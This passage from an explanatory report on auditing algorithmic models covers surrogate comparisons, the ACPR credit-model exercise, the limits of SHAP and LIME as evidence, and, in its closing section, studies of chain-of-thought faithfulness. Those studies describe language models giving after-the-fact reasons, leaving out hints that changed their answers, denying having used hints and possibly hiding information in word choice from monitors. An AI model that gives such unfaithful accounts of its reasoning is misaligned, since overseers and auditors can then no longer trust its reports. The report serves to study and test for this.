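Both models have to be of a type that the auditor can subtract. There is no obvious way to subtract one decision tree from another. Tan and colleagues used a model that adds up a separate curve for each input, with optional extra terms for pairs of inputs:

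g(y) = h<sub>0</sub> + Σ h<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>) + Σ h<sub>ij</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>j</sub>)

Here h<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>) is the contribution of input i, and g(y) is the prediction, on the log-odds scale when the model predicts a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose a postcode in a poor district adds 0.4 to the log-odds of default in the surrogate and 0.1 in the outcome model. For someone whose risk would otherwise be 10%, the postcode raises the risk to about 14.2% according to the vendor's scores, but to only 10.9% according to the repayment records.

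Tan and colleagues tried the method on four risk scores. They already knew, at least in part, how two of the scores worked, so they could check the results.

| Risk score | Typical error of the surrogate | What the comparison found |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon possession among people stopped by New York police | 0.00 on a scale of 0 to 5 | The surrogate recovered the published formula, which gives 3, 1 and 1 points for three inputs and none for the rest |
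| Involvement in a shooting, Chicago Police | 17.2 on a scale of 0 to 500 | Of 16 inputs, the surrogate gave weight only to the eight that the police said they used |
| Loan default, Lending Club | 2.60 on a scale of 2 to 36 | The scores reacted less than actual defaults to the higher risk of borrowers with mortgages in 2007 and 2008 |
| Reoffending, COMPAS | 2.01 on a scale of 1 to 10 | The scores agreed with outcomes on earlier offences, but differed on race, sex and some ages |

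The Chicago result is more impressive than the New York one, since the New York formula was simple enough for almost any method to recover. The Chicago score left out eight inputs, including race and sex, that helped predict shootings in the outcome model. The surrogate still gave them no weight, so it was not just detecting whatever predicts shootings.

The researchers studied loans that the online lender Lending Club made from 2007 to 2011. They suggest that the company may have updated its model slowly as the US housing crisis developed. An auditor in the lender example could look for the same delay by checking whether the vendor's scores changed promptly when the local economy did.

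COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Compared with outcomes, its scores were too high for African Americans and women, and too low for white people and men. They were also low for people aged 18 and 19, who seemed to be at the highest risk. The outcomes may reflect past discrimination, as the researchers point out, so agreement with them would not have shown that the scores were fair.

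The COMPAS findings also rest on the least accurate imitation of the four. No COMPAS surrogate, even a complex one, had a typical error much below two points on the ten-point scale. Tan and colleagues suspected that the data, which the news organisation ProPublica had obtained through a records request, lacked some of the tool's inputs. They devised a test for this: if the audited model used an input that is missing from the log and helps to predict the outcome, the surrogate and the outcome model will both do badly on the same people, so their errors will be correlated. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores. A shortage of data was a less likely cause, because training the surrogate on 3,000 more people reduced its error only from 2.0 to 1.98.

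If important inputs are missing, their effect may appear in the surrogate as an effect of race or sex, so the COMPAS differences are reasons to investigate further. The test can also miss a hidden input that affects the scores but is unrelated to the outcome, because its absence would make only the surrogate less accurate and the errors would not be correlated.

An auditor who applied the method to the bank would face two more problems. The repayment records still leave out refused applicants, and if postcode and home value vary together in the log, a surrogate may assign the effect of one to the other. An auditor with query access can reduce the second problem by sending applications in which the two vary separately and adding the model's outputs to the surrogate's training data. The method's main advantage over a paired test is that the auditor doesn't need to suspect a particular input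 beforehand.

### Nine credit models and two days

The French exercise tested these techniques under realistic conditions. Four banks trained nine models to predict problems with consumer loans, and the ACPR hid them behind an interface that accepted loan applications and returned probabilities. The teams were also given realistic test data. Each of the two sessions lasted two days. The organisers revealed what was inside the models only after the teams had presented their results.

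Most teams chose feature importance methods, especially SHAP, because SHAP is easy to run and produces clear pictures. Dupont was surprised that many trained surrogates, since this takes many queries and gains little if the hidden model is simple. The teams probably did it because they could not tell what type of model they had, and so could not choose a more specialised method. They could train surrogates only for models that responded quickly, and had to study the slow ones in other ways.

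The number of inputs, which ranged from 7 to 322, affected how hard a model was to explain more than the model's complexity did. When a model had hundreds of inputs, many of them correlated, identifying the relevant ones was hard, and explaining them to anyone was harder. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, could be as difficult to explain from outside as a much more elaborate combination of models.

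The ACPR had also deliberately hidden a difference between two of the models, which were identical except for their training data. One bank had added extra examples of people who defaulted with no previous banking incidents, which made past incidents less important in its model. Comparing feature importance could have revealed this, but the puzzle was too difficult for the time available. Some teams noticed that predicted risk stopped changing for loans longer than ten years and guessed that the training data contained few such loans, but they had no way to confirm it.

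A jury of executives from the ACPR and the Banque de France ranked the teams on technical achievement, innovation, presentation and usefulness for regulation and business. The exercise is good evidence of what auditors can do in two days, but the rankings do not measure how accurate the explanations were.

### Explanation techniques in public auditors' guidance

The national audit offices' catalogue covers explanation mainly through questions for the organisation that owns the model. Beckstrom writes that owners need to describe their choice of algorithm clearly, particularly if the model is hard to explain.

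Norway's audit office, Riksrevisjonen, later built a framework from this catalogue and a Dutch one, and applied it to four government AI systems. Auditors using the framework, which appears in *Attachment 3*, rate the answer to each question as low, medium or high. One question is whether the algorithm is explainable and whether its owner tried to balance explainability against performance. Another is whether the owner compared the model with alternatives.

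The Norwegian framework also describes two techniques that an auditor can use by querying the model. It recommends paired tests for exploring why people are treated differently, though the office warns that proxy variables, such as vocational education standing in for gender, are hard to handle. It also recommends counterfactual explanations for checking whether an unjustified reason affects a prediction.

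The audit offices of Brazil, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom have produced a newer catalogue with a helper tool. The NAO's *AI auditing tool* describes its contents as checklists of what auditors should expect at each stage, from governance and data quality to testing before launch and monitoring in use.

France's banking supervisor, the ACPR (2020), recommends that auditors analyse the code and data, and also use explanation methods together with challenger models and benchmark datasets that the auditors prepare themselves. In the lender example, an auditor following this advice would calculate Shapley values for a sample of refused applicants, then check whether the challenger model gave the same applicants a lower risk.

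## How far explanations can be relied on as evidence

Suppose the vendor responds to the paired test with an explanation report, including a bar chart that ranks 20 inputs by the average size of their Shapley values over 5,000 applications. Income comes first, with an average of 3.1 percentage points of predicted risk, and postcode comes last, with 0.15. The vendor argues that the least important of 20 inputs can't have a material effect on decisions. But changing only the postcode reversed 9% of decisions in the auditor's test, so the auditor must find out why the two results conflict.

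### Applying the standard for evidence

Like any other information in an audit, an explanation must be reliable and relevant to the claim. The auditor can judge its reliability by the attributes in the proposed ISA 500.

| Requirement | What the auditor asks | The vendor's report |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does the explanation address the claim? | It compares inputs with each other, while the claim is about decisions |
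| Accuracy | Do the values match what the approved version does? | Unknown until the auditor recalculates some of them |
| Completeness | Does it cover every input and every kind of applicant? | It covers 20 inputs, but the vendor has not explained how it chose the 5,000 applications |
| Authenticity | Is this what the software produced, for this version? | It has no version number |
| Absence of bias | Who chose the technique, the sample and the settings? | The vendor, which wants the claim to hold |
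| Credibility | Is the source competent and independent? | Competent, but not independent |

Under the proposal, auditors must always consider the accuracy and completeness of information that the audited organisation produced. The AUASB notes that this includes outside information that a company adds to its own information system, which could cover a vendor's report in the bank's model records.

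Explanations are often incomplete because many reports show only the top few inputs. In the credit data used by *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, the top five inputs accounted for 67.4% of the total attribution, so a chart showing only those five would have left out about a third.

A vendor can deliberately make explanations misleading, and an auditor who reads only the finished report is unlikely to notice. The best protection is for the auditor to calculate the explanations independently, for applicants the vendor did not choose. In the lender example, the auditor draws 400 applications from the log and estimates the Shapley value of postcode for each, using 50 random orders of the inputs. Each order takes two queries, one with the applicant's own postcode and one with somebody else's, for a total of 40,000 queries. The values average 0.75 points in size, five times the vendor's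 figure.

If the contract doesn't allow that many queries, the auditor can select the applications, have the vendor's staff run their software on them, and recalculate a few of the values. This is weaker evidence, but better than a chart of applications the vendor selected.

### Fidelity on fresh cases

Shapley values have to pass a simple arithmetic check. For each applicant, they should add up to the gap between the model's score and the average score of the comparison group:

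φ<sub>1</sub> + φ<sub>2</sub> + … + φ<sub>20</sub> = f(x) − f̄

The auditor gets the individual values behind the vendor's chart, queries the model on the same applications and compares the values' totals with the model's outputs. If they differ by more than rounding, the vendor may have explained a different version of the model, or log-odds instead of probabilities. A match is only weak evidence that the explanation is accurate, because it confirms the total but not how the vendor divided it among the inputs.

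A stronger test is to use the explanation to predict what the model will do. The auditor takes applicants who were not in the vendor's sample and changes one input for each. If Δ<sub>i</sub> is the actual change in applicant i's score and Δ̂<sub>i</sub> is the change that the explanation implies, then

Fidelity = 1 − Σ (Δ<sub>i</sub> − Δ̂<sub>i</sub>)² / Σ Δ<sub>i</sub>²

Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting no change for anybody scores 0. Suppose a LIME explanation implies that a poorer postcode adds one point of risk for each of four applicants, while the real increases are 2, 1, 0 and 3 points. The fidelity is 1 − 6/14, or about 0.57. The cases have to be new because an explanation that holds for one sample may not hold for a broader population. GRIP's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative* lists this among the weaknesses that a 2025 paper from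 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) found in current techniques.

This test suits LIME but not Shapley values, which do not predict what would happen if one of an applicant's inputs changed.

### What Shapley values leave open

Another model might add between 0 and 6 points of risk depending on how poor the applicant's district is, with an average of 3. An applicant from a district that adds the average 3 points gets a Shapley value of 3 − 3 = 0 for the district, yet moving her to the poorest district would raise her risk by 3 points. Because the Shapley value measures the difference from the average, a value of zero doesn't show that her district has no effect.

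*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem extends to attributions that are both complete and linear. Complete attributions add up to the gap between the score and the average. Attributions are linear if, when the model adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own effect. Shapley values have both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a related technique that requires access to the model's internals.

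Suppose an auditor wants a rule for deciding, from attributions alone, whether a model reacts to a small change in an applicant's home value. The rule's sensitivity is the probability of flagging a model that does react, and its specificity is the probability of clearing one that does not, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If a rule is guaranteed to catch at least 80% of the models it should flag, the share of harmless models it is guaranteed to clear can therefore be no higher than 20%. An auditor could get the same guarantees by ignoring the attributions and flagging models at random 80% of the time. The same limit applies to deciding whether raising an input would raise or lower the score.

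The theorem applies only to types of model flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way further away, as most neural networks can. It does not apply to a simple weighted sum, for which attributions give the right answer. It also describes the worst case, and attributions may be much more reliable for the vendor's model.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested real networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit approvals, and calculated attributions for 20 cases per network. To find the right answers, they made 20 copies of each case with one input moved up or down by as much as 10% of its range. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other local techniques sometimes did much better on tables of data, but not reliably, and they failed on images. The researchers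 saw no way to know in advance which technique would work, except by knowing the data and the model well.

Their alternative is to decide exactly what to find out and then query the model many times. They calculate that, if there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 queries could show whether a group of ten inputs affects it, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. The paired test applied the same principle to one input and took only 800 queries. Its result should therefore count for more than any ranking when assessing the postcode claim.

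### Stability

Most software estimates Shapley values from random samples, so two runs on the same model can produce different rankings. To measure this, the auditor can have the vendor's staff repeat the report 20 times with new random numbers and count how often two inputs change places. For inputs j and k,

Flip rate = min(runs with j above k, runs with k above j) / all runs

If postcode comes last in 13 of the 20 runs and the number of credit cards comes last in the other seven, the flip rate is 35%. The auditor then cannot treat the order of these two inputs as evidence, but can still use the sizes of the values if they barely change between runs.

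In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) measured this kind of noise on a medical dataset by explaining one neural network 20 times, each time with a different random comparison group. With 50 people in the group, 11% of the 435 pairs of inputs had a flip rate above 10%, compared with 4% of pairs when the group had 200 people. An auditor can therefore reduce this noise by using a larger comparison group, which requires more queries.

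The choice of technique also affects stability. In a comparison on artificial data, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found that a fairness check based on explanations was less stable with LIME than with SHAP.

The auditor should also make small changes to the inputs. If x′ is a nearly identical copy of application x, the total movement in the explanation is

Σ |φ<sub>j</sub>(x′) − φ<sub>j</sub>(x)|

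Suppose the auditor adds $200 to an applicant's income, and her predicted risk rises from 14.0% to 14.1%. In the explanation, income's contribution falls from 5 points to 2, while that of her debts rises from 1 point to 4.1. The contributions have changed by a total of 6.1 points, although the predicted risk has changed by only 0.1. This may be sampling noise, which the auditor can check by rerunning both explanations. If the shift persists, the model may respond differently to the two incomes, in which case the change in the explanation is accurate. Either way, the bank should investigate further before telling this applicant that income was the main reason for her refusal.

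Caraker and colleagues proved that when inputs are strongly correlated and about equally useful, no ranking of their importance can be at once faithful (it reflects the model), stable (retraining does not change it) and complete (it puts every pair of inputs in order). This is because two equally accurate models can rely on the same two inputs in opposite orders. A ranking that stays the same for both models must either be wrong about one of them or leave the two inputs tied, which makes it incomplete.

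To see how often the importance order of correlated inputs changes between models, the researchers trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. In 68% of the datasets, at least one correlated pair had a flip rate above 10%. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with several correlated income inputs, 43.2% of refused applicants got a different main reason depending on which of 25 models explained the refusal. Correlation alone is not enough to cause the problem. In data from Lending Club, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order never changed because age mattered about three times as much.

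Caraker and colleagues conclude that if postcode and income are correlated and similarly important, auditing one model for reliance on postcode is no better than tossing a coin. This is too strong for an audit like the one in the lender example, because two retrained models may really differ in how much they rely on postcode, and the auditor is testing only the version the bank approved. But the result does mean that if the vendor retrains the model, the auditor has to test the postcode claim again, even if the new version is equally accurate.

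### Agreement between techniques

Auditors can also explain the same prediction with two techniques and compare the explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often seen techniques disagree about the same prediction. The researchers used the interviews to develop six measures of agreement, four of which compare the k inputs that each technique ranks as most important.

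Suppose SHAP ranks an applicant's inputs as income, repayment history, debts, years in job and postcode, while LIME ranks them as repayment history, income, debts, postcode and home value. They agree on whether each shared input raises or lowers the risk, except for postcode, which raises it according to SHAP and lowers it according to LIME.

| Measure | Share of the top k inputs that… | Result for k = 5 |
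|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | appear in both lists | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| Rank agreement | appear in both lists in the same place | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| Sign agreement | appear in both lists with the same direction | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| Signed rank agreement | match in both place and direction | 1/5 = 0.2 |

The other two measures apply to any set of inputs the auditor chooses. Rank correlation compares the two techniques' overall rankings of those inputs, and pairwise rank agreement is the share of input pairs that both techniques put in the same order. An auditor should report several measures, since the same two explanations can score 0.8 on one and 0.2 on another.

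Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation techniques on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of techniques ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The techniques disagreed more on records of German loan applicants, which had 20 inputs instead of seven. On photographs, however, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The researchers also showed conflicting explanations to people who work with such techniques and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite technique, or did not know what to do.

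Similar disagreement appears in more recent credit models. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs but ordered them differently. LIME's most important input, whether the borrower owned a home, ranked only eleventh under SHAP.

Two explanation techniques can disagree without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that their disagreement is informative only if they measure the same thing, use the same comparison group and change the inputs in the same way. The paper recommends first checking that both techniques explain the same output and divide the data into the same inputs, then comparing how they treat missing inputs.

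In the lender example, this check resolves the conflict over postcode. Both parties explained the default probability but used different lists of inputs. The vendor's list includes a district price index, which the vendor's software looks up from the postcode, so the index changes when the auditor changes the postcode. The vendor's chart gives the index an average of 0.60 points and the postcode field 0.15. The auditor adds the two values for each applicant, before averaging their sizes, and gets 0.75, which matches the independent calculation. The vendor's figures were accurate but split the effect of postcode between two bars.

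Postcode can have a low rank, with an average of 0.75 points, and still reverse far more than 1% of decisions. Suppose that half of all applicants live in poorer districts, and that living in one adds 1.5 points of risk whatever the other inputs are. Each applicant's combined value is then either +0.75 or −0.75. Moving someone from a richer district to a poorer one adds 1.5 points, which turns an approval into a refusal for anyone whose risk was between 10.5% and 12%. If 30 of the 400 applicants in the paired test were in that range, this accounts for 30 of the 36 reversed decisions. The other six went from refusal to approval, so the auditor would still have to look for another cause, such as an interaction with another input.

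If two explanation techniques agree, the auditor can be more confident that the result is not a quirk of one of them. *XALIGN* (2026), which compares SHAP and LIME explanations, makes this point but adds that agreement does not prove that the relationship the model learned is correct or causal. Techniques may also share an error if they fill in missing inputs in the same way.

Developers can also train a model so that different explanation techniques agree about it, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. This is meant to spare users from conflicting explanations, but agreement is weaker evidence if the vendor trained the model to produce it, so an auditor should ask whether the vendor did.

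### Recovering a planted cause

The auditor can check whether a technique works by trying it on a model with a known effect. The auditor cannot retrain the vendor's model, but can write a small program that sends applications to it and alters the scores it returns. Liu and Yang planted the flaws in their clinical models in a similar way.

1. A colleague secretly chooses an input and an effect, for example two extra points of risk in a fifth of all postcodes.
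2. The auditor calculates the explanation with and without the program that adds the effect.
3. The auditor names the input whose values changed, and the colleague reveals the answer.
4. They repeat this with other inputs and with smaller effects, down to the smallest that would matter. In some rounds the colleague plants nothing, to see how often the auditor raises a false alarm.

For Shapley values, the auditor can also calculate how large the change should be. If the planted effect δ depends only on input j, then

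change in φ<sub>j</sub> = δ(x<sub>j</sub>) − δ̄

where δ̄ is the average effect in the comparison group. If a fifth of that group lives in the chosen postcodes, δ̄ is 0.4 points. The value of postcode should rise by 1.6 points for applicants in those postcodes and fall by 0.4 for everyone else, and no other input's value should change. If the technique recovers all of 20 planted effects, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 14% of effects of that kind.

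The auditor can test the vendor's reporting software by writing a simple scorecard that gives each postcode a known number of points, then asking the vendor's staff to explain the scorecard using the same software and settings.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues ran the best-known recovery experiment, reported in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they trained image models to rely on a cue unrelated to the task (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background). Models counted as relying on a cue if adding it to other images made them give the answer linked to that cue more than 85% of the time. In a normal model, this happened less than 10% of the time.

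The researchers tested four attribution techniques, which mark the parts of an image that matter most. They scored how similar the explanations were to each other, or to an ideal explanation that marked only the cue. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity and above 0.75 is high.

| Comparison, for hand X-rays and the hospital tag | Similarity across the four techniques |
|---|---|
| Model that relies on the tag, compared with an explanation marking only the tag | 0.65 to 0.81 |
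| Normal model shown the tag, compared with an explanation marking only the tag | 0.46 to 0.61 |
| The two models' explanations of images without a tag | 0.35 to 0.75 |

The techniques pointed to the tag when the model relied on it, but also, somewhat less strongly, when the model ignored it. On the dog photographs, one technique matched the tag better for the normal model (0.76) than for the model that relied on the tag (0.71). None of the techniques reliably revealed the blurred background.

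The last row of the table represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and has no images that contain it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations would not alert this user. Their evidence is mixed, because three of the four techniques scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which means the two models' explanations did look different. But a real user would rarely have a normal model to compare with, and the difference would not reveal the cause.

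Their experiment with 200 people is more convincing. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model. When nobody had warned them about the cue, the median rating for a model that relied on it was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three types of explanation. The explanations made people less keen on the model but did not lead them to reject it. Among participants who knew about possible cues, only those who used a technique that tests for named concepts rejected the model, with a median rating of 2. An auditor who can only query a model can't use that technique, because it needs the model's internals.

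*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the negative result. It introduces a measure for comparing every type of explanation and concludes that some may be effective at revealing unknown cues. On either study's findings, the auditor in the lender example is better placed than a doctor looking at X-rays, because postcode is a named field that the auditor already suspects. An unsuspected combination of inputs would be harder to find.

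### When explanations reduce the number of queries

Explanations can let an auditor use far fewer queries if they are truthful and the auditor knows what type of model they describe. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies an auditor who receives a decision and an explanation for every query and wants to know whether changing a particular input feature can ever change the decision.

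Explanations save the most queries when a model adds up weighted inputs and approves everyone above a cutoff. If the explanation is a counterfactual, the smallest change that reverses the decision, one query is enough to show whether the model uses a suspect input. That change alters each input in proportion to its weight, so the suspect input changes only if its weight isn't zero. Without explanations, an auditor would need 299 random pairs to be 95% sure of detecting an input that changes the decision in 1% of possible pairs.

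For decision trees, the explanation is the series of tests that led to the decision. The auditor changes one value at a time to explore other branches, and stops when the suspect input appears in an explanation. Yadav and colleagues tried this 1,000 times on each of several trees.

| Data and suspect input | Average queries with explanations | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|
| Credit default, sex | 17 to 54 | 176 to 905 |
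| Adult income, gender | 9 to 11 | 160 to 299 |
| Forest cover, type of wilderness area | 2 | 9 to 17 |

The ranges cover trees of different depths. In the worst case, anchors (rules that cover a range of similar applications) don't reduce the number of queries, but in an experiment on the income data, typical anchors reduced it by more than half.

Explanations reduce the work of testing the postcode claim by less than these results suggest. Yadav and colleagues ask whether an input ever affects a decision, while the vendor claims only that postcode has no material effect. Finding postcode somewhere in a decision tree would not show that it reverses more than 1% of decisions. The vendor's model may also be neither a tree nor a weighted sum.

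Checking explanations from an untrusted vendor can take as many queries as the explanations save. To check an anchor, the auditor samples applications from the range it describes and estimates the share that get the stated decision. Estimating that share to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 18,400 queries by the formula in *XAudit*. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend random testing without explanations if the model's owner is likely to lie.

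A counterfactual is easier to check, at least in part. The auditor can use one query to test whether it gets the opposite decision, then try applications closer to the original. If any of those also gets the opposite decision, the vendor's counterfactual was not the closest. These checks don't help if the vendor answers all the auditor's queries with a different model from the one it uses for real decisions. Yadav and colleagues suggest having a trusted third party run the model instead.

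Auditors can confirm that an input affects an outcome much more easily than they can confirm that it has no effect. If an explanation suggests that changing the postcode would reverse a particular refusal, the auditor can confirm this with a single pair of queries. If an explanation leaves postcode out, the auditor would need hundreds of pairs to support the omission. Auditors can therefore use explanations from almost any source to decide where to look, but should require direct tests before accepting that an input has no effect.

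### What supervisors accept

Financial supervisors have begun to accept explanations they know are imperfect. In *Managing explanations*, the BIS paper that GRIP summarises, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) write that current explanation techniques can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading, but that very strict requirements could keep useful models out of banks. They suggest that supervisors could allow complex models that perform better but are hard to explain, as long as the bank assesses the risks and adds safeguards.

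One suggestion for models that determine how much capital a bank must hold is to limit complex AI to certain types of risk or set an output floor, which stops a model from reducing the requirement below a fixed level. This suggestion reflects its writers' views, not official BIS policy.

The paper also summarises 2025 guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors. Under this guidance, an insurer could use a complex model if it also uses an explanation technique, such as Shapley values or LIME, and recognises the technique's limits. If the risks are high or the explanations are too weak, the insurer could choose a simpler model. If it keeps a model it cannot explain well enough, it should consider other controls, such as human oversight and stricter data management.

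These safeguards limit the harm a poorly understood model can do, but they do not make the explanation more accurate. A supervisor may therefore reasonably let the bank keep using the vendor's model while the auditor rejects the vendor's report as support for the postcode claim. The insurance supervisors also expect auditors to need more technical information than policyholders. By analogy, the bank's auditor has good grounds to request the individual Shapley values, the comparison group and the software settings behind the vendor's bar chart.

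## When a language model explains its own answer

A credit model returns only a score, so the auditor has to calculate an explanation from outside, whereas a language model can write one itself. In the lender example, the bank's language model labels applicants' statements about missed payments "temporary" or "ongoing". Like many current models, it can write reasoning text (a chain of thought) before it answers, and the auditor can also ask it to justify the label afterwards. In the bank's refusal letters, however, the language model describes the credit model's decision rather than its own.

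A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers or justify the answer afterwards, but neither text shows the calculations, involving billions of weights, that produce each word. Reasoning text can affect the answer because the model reads its own earlier words, but the model may also settle on an answer early and then write reasons that fit. When it justifies an answer afterwards, the answer is already part of its input. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) cites an Anthropic study of the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found cases where the model made up plausible steps to support a given answer.

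Asking a model for its reasons resembles inquiry, which under AS 1105 is never sufficient evidence by itself. The PCAOB also considers evaluating the responses an integral part of inquiry. An auditor might evaluate an employee's answer by asking one of the employee's colleagues the same question, and can test a language model's explanation by changing the input and checking whether the explanation fits the new output.

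*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways reasoning text can mislead, each of which needs its own test.

| What the model does | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Decides first and writes plausible reasons for the answer | Plant a factor that changes the answer, and check whether the text mentions it |
| Needs to write the text to reach the answer, but the words do not reflect the computation | Alter or cut the text, and check whether performance falls as expected |
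| Hides information in the choice or order of words | Reword the text without changing its apparent meaning, and check whether performance drops |

An auditor needs only query access to plant a factor. For the other tests, the vendor must let the auditor edit the model's reasoning text before the model continues from it, but many vendors show customers only a summary of that text or nothing at all.

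### The faithfulness test

Faithfulness is whether a model's account of its answer names what in fact changed the answer. To measure it for one factor, the auditor of the bank's language model could proceed as follows:

1. Draw 200 logged statements at random and record the label the model gives each one.
2. Add a line to each statement, saying that a branch employee thinks the other label is right, and send it again.
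3. Pick out the cases in which the model switched to the employee's label.
4. Read the model's account in those cases only, and count how many name the employee's opinion as a reason.

Suppose the added line changes 50 of the 200 labels and appears in the model's explanation in 15 of those 50 cases. Faithfulness is then 15/50, or 30%. The 95% interval is wide, from about 19% to 44%, because the estimate uses only the 50 changed cases rather than all 200.

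Some of the 50 labels might have changed anyway. This model's 3% rate of disagreement with itself would account for roughly six of them. If the employee's opinion changed only the other 44, faithfulness would be 34%.

The audit report should also give the share of all cases in which the factor changed the answer but the explanation didn't mention it, here 35 of 200, or 17.5%. If a second model switched only 10 of 200 labels and its explanations never mentioned the factor, its faithfulness would be zero, but unreported influence would affect only 5% of its cases.

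Accounts with a faithfulness of 30% can still give the auditor useful evidence. Each of the 15 accounts that name the employee's opinion points to a cause that the auditor can confirm with a paired test. If the model named a factor in 30% of affected cases, independently each time, the chance that ten accounts of affected cases would all omit it would be 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 3%. Reading many accounts can therefore reveal a factor that any single account would probably omit, but not one that the model never names.

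A high figure can mislead in the opposite direction, because it covers only the factors the auditor tested. A model's explanations might nearly always mention that it followed an employee's opinion, but never that it marks down statements with spelling mistakes. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures in its own alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

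The test also catches only omissions. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an account incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites one that did not. To look for unsound accounts, the auditor removes a factor that the model cited, such as the applicant's hospital stay if the model gave that as its reason for choosing "temporary". The auditor then runs the case perhaps 20 times, because removing a factor can make a label less likely without reversing it.

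### Early experiments

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer, and found that these changed models' answers but weren't mentioned in the models' reasoning. In an example inspired by that work, Matton, Ness and colleagues (*Walk the Talk?*, 2025) asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

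Matton and colleagues then built a test that covers both omissions and false reasons. A second language model lists the facts in a question and writes versions in which one fact is missing or different. The researchers collect 50 responses to each version and measure the fact's real effect by how far the answers shift. They also measure how often the model's explanations cite that fact as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measures, so a model scores 1 if its citation rates rise exactly in line with the real effects.

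On 30 questions designed to draw out social bias, three models scored between 0.56 and 0.75. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored between 0.30 and 0.50. The uncertainty is large because there were so few questions, and the best medical score had a 90% interval from 0.18 to 0.77. An auditor can learn more from the individual cases. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to choose the long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman with signs of anorexia who had collapsed at cheerleading practice.

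| Fact about the patient | Real effect on the answer | How often the accounts cited it |
|---|---|---|
| Her mental state on arrival | 0.32 | Never |
| Her refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Her vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | Always |

A doctor reading these accounts would have had no reason to suspect that her mental state mattered most.

Models trained to write long reasoning before answering did better, at least in early tests. Chua and Evans found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a planted cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's model without such training. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reported lower rates, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledging the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

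### Measurements from 2026

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated Anthropic's design on 12 models with downloadable weights. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential only if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened in 10,276 cases with the five text-based kinds of hint. Young then used a judging model to determine whether the reasoning text acknowledged the hint. It did in 69.7% of these cases overall, and the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate varied little with model size but greatly with the kind of hint.

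| Source of the suggested answer | Cases in which the reasoning text acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model's own supposed answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| What an automatic grader expects | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 79.4% |

The differences between hints within one model were even larger. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the grader hint 96.4% of the time and the professor's opinion 24.2% of the time. An auditor who had tested only one of these hints would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other.

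Young also searched for keywords in the reasoning text and the final answer separately. On average, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young concludes that models systematically suppress acknowledgement of the hint, but the experiment does not establish this, because the instructions asked the models to select an answer, not to list their influences. Still, an auditor who sees only the final answers may miss most of what the reasoning text contains.

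Asking a model directly doesn't guarantee a true reply either. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning models denied seeing hints they had demonstrably used. Instructions to behave better can backfire. In the mortgage study by Agarwal and colleagues, telling the models to avoid bias made them more likely to give applicants from minority neighbourhoods the vague refusal reason "other".

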